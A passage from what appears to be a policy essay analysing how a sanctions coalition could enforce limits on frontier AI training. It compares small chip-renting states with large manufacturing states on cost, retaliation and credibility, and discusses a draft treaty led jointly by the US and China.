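By contrast, a large manufacturer with millions of chips at home can keep its project running after imports stop, so the coalition has much more reason to add broad pressure. But broad sanctions would cost the coalition's companies a lot of money, and the target could shut down car factories in distant countries.

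| | Small state that rents its computing | Large state that makes essential goods |
|---|---|---|
| Can narrow sanctions deny it a frontier run? | Usually | Slowly, if at all |
| Cost of broad sanctions to the coalition | Low | High |
| Power to retaliate | Little | Great |
| Is a broad threat believable? | Yes | Doubtful |

The threat of broad sanctions is therefore most believable against the states where the coalition least needs it. It would help most against a state between these two extremes, with many chips on its own soil but few exports that others can't replace. A country that hosts foreign-owned data centres could put itself in that position by seizing them. The owners could refuse repairs and software updates, but the chips would not stop working at once, so the threat of losing other trade might prevent the seizure.

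The New York Fed's findings and China's retaliation concern large targets, so they are little guide to how sanctions would affect small ones. In either case, the government may protect its AI project and let civilians bear the losses, though a state that only rents its chips is less able to do this.

Who is in the coalition also matters. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China would lead it together. China's control of gallium and rare earths would then strengthen the sanctions instead of deterring them, and few holdouts could retaliate with comparable damage. If the coalition held together, evidence from their rivalry probably overstates the losses it would suffer.
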